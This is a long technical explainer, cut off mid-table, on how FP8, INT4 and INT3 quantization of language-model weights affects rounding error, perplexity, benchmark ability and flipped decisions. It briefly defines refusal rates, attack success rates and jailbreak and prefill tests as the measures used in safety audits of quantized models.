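# How INT4 and INT3 quantization change a language model's abilities and safety, compared with FP8

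## What is quantization, and how do FP8, INT4 and INT3 differ?

Quantization shrinks a neural network by storing its numbers in fewer bits. A large language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. To process text, the model multiplies these weights by activations, the temporary numbers that represent the text as it passes from one layer to the next. Developers usually publish weights in a 16-bit format, FP16 or BF16. FP8, or 8-bit floating point, halves the space they need. INT4 and INT3 are 4-bit and 3-bit integer formats, which allow each weight only 16 and 8 possible values, respectively.

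Chat models on laptops and phones are usually 4-bit copies, often made by a third party with a single command (Kaya, 2026, *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*). The developer ran its safety tests on the original model. Whoever makes the copy usually checks that it is still capable, but people mostly assume that it still refuses the same requests.

Quantization makes a model much smaller and can make it faster. llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers, includes a *quantize* tool whose documentation gives figures for Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with about 8 billion weights. At 16 bits, the file takes 14.96 GiB and the test machine generates 29 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. A common 4-bit build takes 4.58 GiB and generates 72 tokens per second. The smallest of the standard 3-bit builds takes 3.41 GiB but is no faster,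 at 70 tokens per second.

Quantization speeds up text generation because the processor has to fetch the weights from memory for every token it generates, and the fetching takes longer than the arithmetic. When the model reads the user's prompt, it processes all the tokens at once, and the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching. In *“Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death”?*, Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2025) found that the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights, ran on 4 data-centre GPUs with 4-bit weights at speeds that had taken 16 GPUs in BF16.

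### Rounding a group of weights to integers

An integer format has evenly spaced levels. To use one, the software takes a group of neighbouring weights, finds the smallest and the largest, and lays the levels out between them. MLX, Apple's machine-learning library, does this as follows, with *b* for the bit-width:

scale = (largest − smallest) / (2^b − 1)

code = round((weight − smallest) / scale)

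restored weight = smallest + scale × code

The file stores the codes, plus one scale and one offset (here the smallest weight) for each group. For example, the weights in a group might be −0.30, −0.12, −0.02, 0.05, 0.11 and 0.45, which span 0.75. INT4 has 16 levels, with 15 steps between them, so the scale is 0.75 / 15 = 0.05. The second weight, −0.12, is 3.6 steps above the smallest, so it rounds to code 4, which decodes to −0.30 + 4 × 0.05 = −0.10.

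| Original | INT4 code | Restored from INT4 | INT3 code | Restored from INT3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
| −0.12 | 4 | −0.10 | 2 | −0.09 |
| −0.02 | 6 | 0.00 | 3 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 7 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.02 |
| 0.11 | 8 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.13 |
| 0.45 | 15 | 0.45 | 7 | 0.45 |

INT4 rounding changes each weight by at most half a step, or 0.025. INT3 divides the same range into only seven steps, each about 0.107 wide, and two weights of opposite sign (−0.02 and 0.05) round to the same number.

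Now suppose the last weight were 2.70 instead of 0.45. The INT4 step would grow to 0.20, so −0.12 and −0.02 would both become −0.10, while 0.05 and 0.11 would both become 0.10. The one large value would remove most of the detail from the other weights. To limit this loss, low-bit formats give each small group of weights, typically 32, 64 or 128, its own scale, so an outlier reduces precision only within its group.

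Some formats leave out the offset and centre the levels on zero. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, describes both kinds in llama.cpp. Q4_0 stores only a scale for each block of 32 weights. Q4_1 also stores a minimum, which suits blocks whose weights are mostly on one side of zero.

### How FP8 spaces its levels

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign, a few exponent bits pick a power of two, and the mantissa bits pick a position between that power and the next. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) defines two 8-bit layouts. E4M3 has 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits, and its largest value is 448. E5M2 has 5 exponent bits and 2 mantissa bits, so it reaches 57,344 but has half as many levels between consecutive powers of two. The paper recommends E4M3 for weights and activations and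 E5M2 for gradients. Gradients matter only in training, so FP8 nearly always means E4M3 in comparisons of finished models.

Three mantissa bits give eight levels for each doubling in value. Between 1 and 2 the levels are 0.125 apart, between 2 and 4 they are 0.25 apart, and from 256 up to the maximum they are 32 apart. Because the gap grows with the value, the rounding error is at most about 6% of the value, except below 2⁻⁶ (about 0.016), where the gaps stop shrinking. In the INT4 group above, the largest possible error was 0.025 for every weight, which is also about 6% of a weight of 0.45 but half of a weight of 0.05.

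FP8 needs scales too, since a tensor (one of the model's arrays of numbers) may not fit the format's range. The software rescales the tensor so that its largest value is near 448. But FP8 can use far fewer scales than INT4, often one for a whole channel (a row of a weight matrix) or even a whole tensor.

The spacing between representable values matters even when the number of bits is the same. Micikevicius and colleagues rounded a GPT-3 model with 1.3 billion weights to two 8-bit formats, E4M3 floating point and integer, using one scale per channel for the weights and one per tensor for the activations. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 10.19 for the 16-bit model, 10.29 for the E4M3 version and 12.74 for the integer version.

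In *INT v.s. FP*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that whether integers or floating point are more accurate depends on the ratio between the largest value that shares a scale and the typical (root-mean-square) one. They calculated that 8-bit integers are more accurate than E4M3 when this ratio is below 7.55. In tensors from Llama-3.1-8B with one scale per channel, the ratio was about 12 or higher in a quarter of cases, which favours floating point. With one scale for every 32 values, it was below 3 in three quarters of cases, which favours integers. At four bits, floating point is more accurate even with blocks of 32, because the crossover is 2.04 and the lowest ratio measured in the unaltered tensors was 2.28. A rotation that spreads outliers over their neighbours lowered the minimum to 1.91, but most tensors stayed above the crossover.

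### The 4-bit floating-point formats

That result is the argument for FP4, a group of formats whose 16 codes represent unevenly spaced values. The usual layout, E2M1, can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with either sign. MXFP4 groups these numbers into blocks of 32 that share a scale, which must be a power of two. NVFP4, Nvidia's version, uses blocks of 16 and a finer E4M3 scale, with one more scale for the whole tensor. NF4 spaces its values to match a bell curve, because weights tend to cluster around zero.

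*A Comprehensive Evaluation on Quantization Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) also argues that because weights cluster this way, INT4's outer levels are rarely used, and MXFP4 makes fuller use of its 16 codes. But a format also includes a scale, and MXFP4's is crude because it is limited to powers of two. When Kaya built 4-bit copies of three small chat models, the MXFP4 copies differed more from the originals than INT4 copies with groups of 64 did. Kaya measured this by the likelihood that each copy gave to the original model's own replies to harmless prompts.

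### Which numbers get rounded

Engineers label a quantized build by the number of bits it uses for weights (W) and activations (A). FP8 serving is normally W8A8, meaning both use 8 bits and the GPU multiplies them in that form. INT4 serving is normally W4A16. The weights are stored in memory as 4-bit codes, which the software expands just before use, and the activations stay in 16 bits.

The difference arises because activations contain outliers up to 100 times larger than the average, as Kurtić and colleagues note, and a few evenly spaced levels represent such a wide range poorly. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can now multiply NVFP4 numbers directly, according to *Search Your Block Floating Point Scales!* (2026), so 4-bit activations are possible in hardware. Most INT4 builds that people download still round only the weights.

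A comparison of FP8 with INT4 therefore changes several things at once. Kurtić and colleagues tested an FP8 build that rounded each weight to the nearest level, used one scale per output channel, and rounded the activations separately for each token. Their INT4 build used one scale per 128 weights and chose the codes with GPTQ, a method that uses sample text to compensate for errors. It did not round the activations, so it avoided the activation error that the FP8 build had. If two such builds behave differently, the number of bits is only one possible cause.

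The hardware can also change the comparison. According to the *FP8 W8A8* documentation for vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, vLLM runs FP8 models with 8-bit weights and activations on Nvidia's Hopper and Ada Lovelace GPUs, but with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations (W8A16) on the older Turing and Ampere GPUs. The same FP8 file can therefore run with different arithmetic on an H100 (Hopper) and an A100 (Ampere).

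Weight-only rounding speeds up generation, where memory is the bottleneck, and W8A8 also speeds up the arithmetic. Kurtić and colleagues found that W4A16 was the cheapest option for a machine answering one query at a time, while the W8A8 formats generally gave the highest throughput on a machine shared by many users. This gives people running a model for themselves good reason to pick 4-bit weights, and operators of busy servers good reason to pick FP8.

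Operators can also quantize the KV cache, which holds the "keys" and "values" that a model's attention layers computed for earlier tokens. The model keeps these while it generates text so it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The cache grows with the length of the conversation, and operators can store it in 8 or 4 bits whatever the format of the weights. A label such as W4A16 doesn't specify the cache's precision. Kurtić and colleagues did not study KV cache quantization.

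### Bits per weight

A format's name doesn't give its full size, because the scales also take up space. For example, an MLX build with 4-bit codes and groups of 64 weights stores a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset for each group. This adds 32 / 64 = 0.5 bits per weight, for an average of 4.5 bits. With groups of 32, the average is 5 bits.

GGUF files match their labels even less closely. GGUF is llama.cpp's file format, and its most popular quantization types are the k-quants, such as Q4_K_M and Q3_K_S. A k-quant divides the weights into super-blocks of 256, splits each super-block into smaller groups, and rounds the groups' scales as well to save space. It also gives some tensors more bits than others. The final letter of the name stands for small, medium or large. All k-quants are weight-only.

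| Format | What it stores besides the codes | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| INT3, groups of 64 | 16-bit scale and offset per group | 3.50 |
| Q3_K_S | nested scales, mixed precision | 3.64 |
| MXFP4 | 8-bit scale per 32 weights | 4.25 |
| Q3_K_L | nested scales, mixed precision | 4.30 |
| INT4, groups of 64 | 16-bit scale and offset per group | 4.50 |
| NVFP4 | 8-bit scale per 16 weights | 4.50 |
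| Q4_K_M | nested scales, mixed precision | 4.89 |
| INT4, groups of 32 | 16-bit scale and offset per group | 5.00 |

The k-quant figures are from llama.cpp for Llama-3.1-8B. They average over the whole file, including the tensors kept at higher precision. The other figures come from the arithmetic above. By these figures, a "3-bit" Q3_K_L build uses slightly more bits per weight than a "4-bit" MXFP4 build.

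Published figures for the same format also differ. Kurt lists Q4_K_M at about 4.5 bits per weight, but the Q4_K_M file in the same study is 69.41% smaller than the 16-bit original, which works out to 4.89 bits. Kaya's Q4_K_M builds, which are of smaller models, came to 5.00 bits. So when a study finds that Q4_K_M does less damage than some other 4-bit build, part of the reason may be that it uses more bits per weight, up to 0.5 more than INT4 with groups of 64 and up to 0.75 more than MXFP4.

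Everything described so far is post-training quantization, which rounds a finished model. The simplest method, round-to-nearest (RTN), moves each weight to the nearest level, while GPTQ and AWQ choose the codes more carefully. In quantization-aware training, the developer simulates the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it. This requires a training run, which a hobbyist converting a downloaded model usually cannot afford. Nearly all the builds in the safety audits use post-training quantization.

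### General ability and safety behaviour

Quantizing a model to fewer bits can change its general ability and its safety behaviour. General ability means performance on standard benchmarks of school mathematics, exam knowledge, coding and instruction following. Perplexity is a stand-in for these benchmarks that takes less compute to measure. Safety behaviour means how the model responds to requests that its developer trained it to decline.

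Researchers mostly report safety behaviour as one of two rates. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain harmful content. These attempts are often jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around the model's training. Some tests also prefill the reply by supplying its first few words ("Sure, here is") and letting the model continue.

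The two rates do not have to add up to 100%, even on the same prompts. A badly damaged build may answer a harmful request with gibberish, which is neither a refusal nor a successful attack. Kaya's scoring labels such replies separately, as "incoherent".

Both rates also depend on how replies are scored. A keyword search for phrases like "I can't help" takes little compute, but it fails when the test itself has written the opening of the reply. Most recent studies have a second language model judge the full text. In Kaya's prefill test of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, the judge found harmful content in 21.1% of the replies, compared with 38.3% according to human labels. Much of the gap came from replies that hit the 128-token limit just as they had begun to comply, which the human labels counted as harmful and the judge tended not to. Attack success rates from different studies are therefore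 hard to compare. The change between an original model and its quantized copy is more trustworthy if both are scored the same way, though a judge that misses harm can understate that change too.

Careful audits also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate. XSTest, a common test for this, has 250 safe prompts, and Kaya added 210 more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

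## How much larger is the rounding error at 4 and 3 bits?

On ordinary weights, a typical INT4 rounding error is about five times as large as a typical FP8 error, and a typical INT3 error is about eleven times as large. The harm to a model depends more closely on the squared error, which is about 24 times as large as FP8's for INT4 and about 128 times as large for INT3. These figures come from a short calculation that agrees fairly well with measurements at 4 bits but becomes unreliable at around 3 bits.

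### The error of evenly spaced levels

Suppose neighbouring levels are a distance *s* apart. A weight that falls between two levels moves to the nearer one, so its error is between −s/2 and s/2. If the levels are close together, the weight is about equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap. Averaging the squared error over the gap then gives

mean squared error = s² / 12

*Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) traces this model of rounding error to a 1948 paper by W. R. Bennett. Engineers call the mean squared error the "error power."

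With symmetric levels, the software chooses *s* so that the largest absolute weight in the group, *M*, lands on the top level. INT8 has 127 levels above zero, INT4 has 7 and INT3 has 3, so the steps are M/127, M/7 and M/3. Going from INT8 to INT4 multiplies the error power by (127/7)², or about 330, and going from INT4 to INT3 multiplies it by (7/3)², or about 5.4. These factors are larger than the common rule of thumb predicts, which is that removing a bit doubles the step and quadruples the error power. The difference arises because a symmetric format leaves one code unused, and one code is a larger share of INT3's 8 codes than of INT8's 256.

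To turn this into a percentage, we need to know how *M* compares with a typical weight. Suppose the weights follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and *M* is 3σ. The INT4 step is then 3σ/7, or 0.43σ. Dividing by √12 gives a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.124σ, which is 12.4% of a typical weight.

FP8 needs a separate calculation because its step grows with the value. Chen and colleagues average the squared error over one doubling and find that it is 1 / (24 × 2^(2m)) of the squared size of the values, where *m* is the number of mantissa bits. E4M3 has three, which gives 1/1536. The square root is 2.6%. (The 6% in the previous section was the worst case for a single value.)

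| Format | Step when M = 3σ | Typical error | Error power relative to FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 0.024σ | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| FP8 E4M3 | grows with the value | 2.6% | 1 |
| INT4 | 0.43σ | 12.4% | 24 |
| INT3 | 1.00σ | 28.9% | 128 |

The table assumes bell-shaped weights, rounding to the nearest level and an exact scale. Three standard deviations is slightly pessimistic for a group of 128 weights, where the largest averages about 2.8 standard deviations. Integrating the bell curve gap by gap also gives 28.9% for INT3, so assuming that errors spread evenly across each gap doesn't change the result, even with gaps that wide.

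Using a symmetric grid makes more difference. The MLX grid described earlier runs from the smallest weight to the largest and uses every code, so it has 15 steps at 4 bits and 7 at 3 bits. On the same weights, its errors are 11.5% and 24.7%, and going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies the error power by 4.6 instead of the symmetric grid's 5.4.

### FP8 against INT8

By this calculation, FP8 is almost four times as noisy as INT8. FP8 uses four of its bits for the exponent, which lets it cover a huge range that well-behaved weights don't fill. INT8 places all its codes within the range that the group's weights occupy.

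The comparison changes when a few values are much larger than the rest. INT8's error is proportional to the largest value in the group, while FP8's error on each value is proportional to that value, so an outlier has almost no effect on its neighbours. With an exact scale, the two formats are equally accurate when the largest value is about 11 times the typical one. Chen and colleagues report a lower crossover of 7.55 because they assume the power-of-two scales of the MX formats, which they model as making the INT8 step 1.5 times wider than necessary. In the most extreme tensor they measured, the largest value was 60 times the typical one, which would give INT8 an error of about 14%, while FP8's would still be near 2.6%.

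Measurements on real tensors are close to the theory. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chen and colleagues found an FP8 error equivalent to about 2.7% that barely varied between tensors, while INT8 with blocks of 32 averaged the equivalent of 1.0%. When they ran 12 models with both weights and activations in 8 bits, INT8 stayed closer to the original model than FP8 did in all 12. This is consistent with the earlier result of Micikevicius and colleagues, in which 8-bit integers did much worse than E4M3, because their integer model used one scale for a whole activation tensor, so outliers set the step size for all the other values.

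### Outliers and group size

For an integer format, the error depends on the crest factor, which is the ratio between the largest value in a group and the typical one. Each unit of crest factor adds about 0.2 percentage points of error in INT8, 4.1 in INT4 and 9.6 in INT3. An outlier that raises the crest factor to 8 therefore results in an error of only 1.8% in INT8, but 33% in INT4 and 77% in INT3.

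Jokar illustrates this with a group of 16 values, one of them an outlier, whose crest factor is 3.7. In a group of 128, the same outlier raises the crest factor to about 6.6, because the extra ordinary values lower the average without changing the peak. By the formula above, the INT4 error rises from 15% to 27%, and it affects 127 ordinary weights instead of 15.

The usual remedy is to quantize in smaller groups. The ratios below are the medians Chen and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B for weights, activations and gradients combined. The errors are calculated from the formula, again assuming an exact scale.

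| Values sharing a scale | Median crest factor | INT8 error | INT4 error | INT3 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole channel | 6.20 | 1.4% | 26% | 60% |
| 32 | 2.48 | 0.6% | 10% | 24% |
| 16 | 2.16 | 0.5% | 9% | 21% |

Most of the benefit comes from using groups at all. Halving the group size from 32 to 16 helps much less, and with 16-bit scales it would add another half a bit of storage per weight.

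For bell-shaped weights, going from groups of 64 to groups of 32 should cut the error power by about 22%, since smaller groups span a narrower range. In Kaya's 4-bit builds, this change cut the loss on the likelihood measure described earlier by 25% in Qwen2.5-3B (from 0.144 to 0.108 nats per token), 32% in Llama-3.2-3B (from 0.038 to 0.026) and 25% in Qwen3-4B (from 0.138 to 0.104). A nat is a unit of log-probability. The 8-bit builds lost at most 0.002 nats per token.

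Cutting off the outliers would also shrink the step, but Jokar notes that extreme values carry information the output depends on. Deleting the few outlier dimensions of the activations damages a model far more than deleting the same number of random ones. Many recent methods instead rotate the values before rounding. They multiply a layer's inputs by a matrix and its weights by the inverse, which spreads each outlier across its neighbours but doesn't change what the layer would compute without rounding. In Jokar's group of 16, a rotation lowered the crest factor from 3.7 to 1.9 and the measured INT4 error from about 14% to 8%.

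### Unevenly spaced 4-bit levels

FP4's steps get wider away from zero. *Four Over Six* (2025) describes them as 0.5 wide up to 2, 1 wide from 2 to 4, and 2 wide from 4 to 6. If M is the largest value, the step near zero is M/12, compared with M/7 for INT4. Near the top it is M/3, which is as coarse as INT3. Most weights are near zero, so FP4 usually has a smaller error than INT4. For the bell-shaped weights used above, the error is about 11% for FP4 and 12.4% for INT4.

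That is a small gain, and the scale can easily undo it. MXFP4's power-of-two scale can make every step up to twice as wide as necessary. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference* (2026) found that MXFP4's error power was 1.43 times NVFP4's on bell-shaped test data. NF4 places its levels so that each is used equally often when the data follow a bell curve. Jokar points out that this makes the fullest use of the codes but doesn't minimise squared error.

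With the same block size and scale type, FP4 stayed closer to the original than INT4 in all 12 models Chen and colleagues tested, for both the MX and the NV versions. After a rotation, the integer version of NVFP4 won in all 12, but this is weaker evidence because rotation often makes NVFP4 worse. In Llama-3.1-70B, it raised NVFP4's perplexity from 3.5 to 79.8. A user would really be choosing between the rotated integer format and unrotated NVFP4, and in Chen and colleagues' figures each of these is ahead in six models.

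The theoretical crossover between INT4 and FP4 is also biased slightly in INT4's favour, because Chen and colleagues simplify the derivation by using 8 instead of 7 as INT4's largest code, which understates INT4's error by an eighth. *MixFP4* (2026) redoes the derivation with 7, which can only move the crossover in FP4's favour.

### How RTN, GPTQ and AWQ choose the rounded values

So far every weight has moved to its nearest level, which is what RTN does. But a layer adds up many products of weights and inputs, so errors in different weights can cancel. GPTQ exploits this. It looks for the rounded matrix Ŵ that minimises

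‖WX − ŴX‖²

where W is the original matrix, X holds the inputs that the layer receives on some sample text, and the bars mean the sum of the squares of all entries. An error in a weight that multiplies large inputs counts for more, and errors that offset each other count for less.

GPTQ rounds the weights in order and, after each one, adjusts those it hasn't rounded yet to make up for the error. Take two weights from the example in the previous section, −0.12 and −0.02, whose levels were 0.05 apart, and suppose their two inputs are always equal. The output then depends only on the sum of the weights, which is −0.14. RTN rounds them to −0.10 and 0.00, so the sum is off by 0.04. GPTQ also rounds the first weight to −0.10, which is 0.02 too high, so it lowers the second from −0.02 to −0.04 before rounding it to −0.05. The sum is now −0.15, which is off by only 0.01. The second weight is further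 from its original value than under RTN, but the layer's output is more accurate.

AWQ also uses sample text, but it still rounds each weight to the nearest level. It finds the weights that multiply large activations, scales them up before rounding, and scales the matching activations down by the same factor. The rounding step stays about the same size as long as the larger weights don't widen their group's range much, so the relative error in those weights gets smaller.

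Neither AWQ nor GPTQ is guaranteed to reduce the loss at 4 bits. Kaya made AWQ and GPTQ builds in the same format as the round-to-nearest ones, with groups of 64. AWQ cut the loss from 0.144 to 0.080 nats per token in Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.038 to 0.032 in Llama-3.2-3B. GPTQ's loss in Llama-3.2-3B was 0.043, slightly worse than plain rounding, and its Qwen2.5-3B build failed, with a loss of 9.3.

The choice of quantization method matters much more at 3 bits than at 4. In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 76 quantized configurations and measured the share of the original benchmark performance each one retained, after subtracting the score expected from guessing. Going from 4 bits to 3 lowered this share by a median of 43.7 percentage points with RTN, 12.7 with GPTQ, 10.8 with AWQ and 5.9 with SpQR, which keeps a small fraction of outlier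 weights at higher precision.

### From the layers to the model's loss

Zhou and colleagues split the noise from a rounded layer into three factors: the size of the weight error, the strength of the correct signal, and how much the layer's inputs amplify the error. Lowering the bit-width changes almost only the size of the weight error. The choice of method affects both the size of the error and how much the inputs amplify it, and RTN does badly on both at 3 bits.

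Each later layer receives slightly wrong inputs and adds its own error. Zhou and colleagues found that errors can shrink, persist or grow as they pass through the layers, but grow less in larger models. In 98.3% of 177 comparisons between builds that differed only in bit-width, the build with less noise relative to signal retained more ability.

There is also a theoretical link between the weight error and the final loss. Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, show that when errors are small,

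perplexity of the build ≈ original perplexity + Σ αₗ tₗ²

Here tₗ² is the squared weight error of layer *l* relative to its squared weights. The constant αₗ expresses how sensitive the model is to errors in that layer, and it doesn't depend on the quantization method. The reasoning is that training has brought the weights close to a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero, so a small change in the weights raises the loss in proportion to the square of that change. The theorem is about errors in the weights, so it doesn't directly apply to GPTQ's objective, which measures errors in a layer's output.

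If the theorem holds down to 3 bits, going from 4 bits to 3 should multiply the increase in perplexity by roughly 5, just as it multiplies the squared error. In the paper's measurements on Llama-3.1-8B, whose original perplexity is 5.61, GPTQ raises perplexity by 0.32 at 4.25 bits per weight and by 1.53 at 3.25, a factor of 4.8. For the NF format the factor is 5.8. So for this model, the increase in perplexity is much larger at 3 bits, but by about as much as the squared error predicts. The methods also differ more at 3 bits, as they did in the benchmarks. Their perplexity ranges from 5.83 to 5.98 at about 4.25 bits and from 6.39 to 8.06 at 3.25.

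Chen and colleagues made a similar check of 4-bit integers against FP8. They measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between each build and its original, which shows how far the build's next-token probabilities have moved. It also grows with the squared error when the error is small. For blocks of 32 with a typical crest factor and the MX scale, the formulas give INT4 an error power 36 times that of FP8. INT4's measured divergence was 34 to 114 times that of FP8, depending on the model. The formulas are therefore roughly right, but they give close to a best case because they describe typical blocks, and models with unusual outliers do worse.

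### Models trained on more data lose more

Two models of the same size can lose very different amounts of performance from the same rounding. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) reports experiments that varied model size and the amount of training text, then quantized the finished models. At every size, models trained on more text lost more performance from quantization. For a fixed amount of text, larger models lost less. The paper suggests that a model trained on more text packs more information into each weight, so changing the weights destroys more of it. Past some point, further training can therefore make the quantized model worse even though the original is still improving.

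The data from Zhou and colleagues partly fit this pattern. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. At 3 bits with RTN, Llama-2-7B retained 60.0% of its benchmark performance and Llama-3-8B only 39.3%. With GPTQ, the figures were 81.6% and 67.5%. But with AWQ and SpQR, the two models were within a percentage point of each other, so careful rounding seems able to remove most of the difference. The models also differ in design, so training data may not be the only cause.

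Later work mostly concerns training in low precision rather than rounding a finished model. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) derives bounds on the error of low-precision training in linear regression, which is much simpler than a language model. It also describes empirical laws that add a precision term to the usual formula relating loss to model size and data. These laws don't predict the effects of rounding a model after training.

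### Is there a cliff at 3 bits?

The measurements support the claim that the small-error theory stops working at around 3 bits. This is weaker than the common claim that 4-bit models are fine and quality collapses at 3 bits. Malinovskii and colleagues found that actual and predicted perplexity agreed above 3 bits in Llama-3.1-8B and diverged below that. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar prediction, based on KL divergence and calibrated on a single build of the model. Calibrating at 4 or 6 bits gives matching results, but the paper advises against calibrating at 3.

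Some models leave the small-error range even earlier. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured round-to-nearest builds from 8 bits down to 2. The small-error relation between divergence and changed decisions held up to a divergence of about 0.25 nats. The median 4-bit build was well within that range, with a divergence of 0.108 nats, but the worst reached 0.75 nats.

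Leaving the range of a formula is different from collapsing, though. For that the best evidence is how much ability each model keeps at each bit-width. Zhou and colleagues quantized five sizes of Qwen3 with GPTQ:

| Performance retained (%) | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 100.7 | 100.8 | 100.1 | 100.2 | 100.1 |
| 4 bits | 70.8 | 80.7 | 95.4 | 95.9 | 98.1 |
| 3 bits | 30.6 | 44.2 | 72.4 | 81.2 | 87.9 |
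| 2 bits | 6.3 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 8.4 |

The smallest model loses more than a quarter of its performance at 4 bits, about as much as the 4B model loses at 3 bits. The smallest model's performance declines steadily, with no obvious sharp drop. The 14B model loses 10 points between 4 and 3 bits and then 80 points between 3 and 2. If any bit-width causes a sharp drop in all of these models, it is 2 bits.

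The claim about 3-bit weights depends partly on where researchers set the threshold. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) tested models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and called 4-bit weights nearly lossless and 3-bit weights "risky", which it defined as a loss of 3% or more. Even a loss that grows smoothly as bit-width falls will cross such a threshold at some bit-width.

The evidence for a collapse at 2 bits is much stronger. A 2-bit grid has three steps, each 2σ wide on the bell-shaped weights used above, and the typical error is 58%. Felicio found that 94–100% of next-token choices changed at 2 bits. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026), accuracy at recalling facts declined gradually down to 4 bits but was zero at 2 bits. The 4-bit models usually ranked the correct answer among their top few, while the 2-bit models ranked it thousands of places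 down. *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with fewer than 2 billion weights fail completely at 2 bits. Models with 4 billion or more can keep some knowledge if the groups are small and there is enough calibration text, but their reasoning still collapses.

*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) places the threshold in the same region for GGUF files. It tested three Polish-focused models with 7 to 11 billion weights on 67 tool-use tasks, and all three collapsed between Q3_K_M and Q2_K. One showed no significant loss from 8 bits down to Q3_K_M. But this doesn't show that INT3 is safe, because Q3_K_M uses more bits than plain INT3. In Llama-3.1-8B, Q3_K_M falls between Q3_K_S (3.64 bits per weight) and Q3_K_L (4.30), while plain INT3 with groups of 64 uses 3.50.

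## How does rounding error change a model's answers?

To pick the next token, a language model gives every candidate a score, called a logit, and in the simplest setting it outputs the candidate with the highest score. Rounding the weights shifts all of these scores slightly, and the output changes if the shifts put a different candidate on top. Errors of about 1 point won't change the output if the top candidate leads by 6 points, but they may well change it if the lead is only 0.2 points.

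A decision's margin is the size of the chosen option's lead over the runner-up. A decision flips when the original model and a quantized version choose differently on the same input.

### A formula for the chance of a flip

Take a choice between two options, A and B, and let *m* be A's score minus B's score in the original model. Quantization adds an error to this difference. Suppose the error favours A as often as B and follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The decision flips when the error points against the preferred option and is larger than the margin, so

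P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Only the ratio of margin to noise matters.

The typical weight error calculated in the previous section was 12.4% for INT4 and 28.9% for INT3. Small errors in the scores should grow in proportion to the weight error, so 1 unit of noise in the scores at 4 bits would become about 2.3 units at 3 bits.

| Margin | Chance of a flip, σ = 1 | Chance of a flip, σ = 2.3 |
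|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 41% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 19% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 4.1% |

The closest decision is close to a coin toss at either noise level. The decision with the widest gap almost never flips at the lower level but flips about once in 24 times at the higher one. So the extra noise at 3 bits mostly adds flips among decisions that were fairly secure at 4 bits, and has relatively little effect on those that were already fragile.

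The basic pattern holds in experiments on two diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) reports that with 4-bit weights and activations, 47% of near-tied token choices flipped in one model and 51% in the other, close to the 50% that the formula gives for a margin of zero. With σ fitted to the data, the formula's predictions differed from the observed flip rates by an average of 0.1 percentage points in the first model and 0.8 in the second.

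Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, studied models that answer questions by choosing from a list of options. For one of these models, the original gave its top option a probability below 0.7 on 16% of the test questions. Those questions accounted for 86% of the flips in the NVFP4 build, 90% in the Q4_K_M build and 98% in the FP8 build. NVFP4 still flipped 11 of the 18,125 questions on which the original was at least 90% confident.

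The same rounding can therefore look harmless on one test and damaging on another. *Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026) rounded a model with 421 million weights that also chooses between listed options. The 4-bit version changed 4.3% of decisions on questions similar to the model's training data but 21.4% on public benchmark questions, where the original was near chance and so had little margin. *QuantiBias* (2026) uses the same formula to argue that refusals of overtly harmful requests have wide margins.

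### Flips that cancel out

Benchmark scores can hide flips because a build may correct some of the original's mistakes while making new ones. As Felicio notes, Xu and colleagues measured flips in compressed copies of BERT, an earlier text model, in 2021. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) applied the measurement to compressed language models. Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, accuracy stayed within 2% of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only the scheme with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations caused hardly any flips.

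The flip rate counts changes in both directions. The net shift is what remains after opposite changes cancel, and overall accuracy and refusal rates can show only this net shift.

*The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) measured both in eight reward models. A reward model scores the quality of a reply with a single number, and developers use these scores to train chat models or to choose the best of several replies. The test, RewardBench, has 2,985 pairs of replies, and a model is right if it gives the higher score to the reply labelled as better. Quantizing the models to 4 bits with NF4, FP4, RTN with INT4 levels, or GPTQ changed between 1.1% and 12.3% of decisions, depending on the model and the method.

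| Reward model | Method | Decisions changed | Newly wrong | Newly right | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | INT4, RTN | 12.33% | 258 | 110 | −4.96 |
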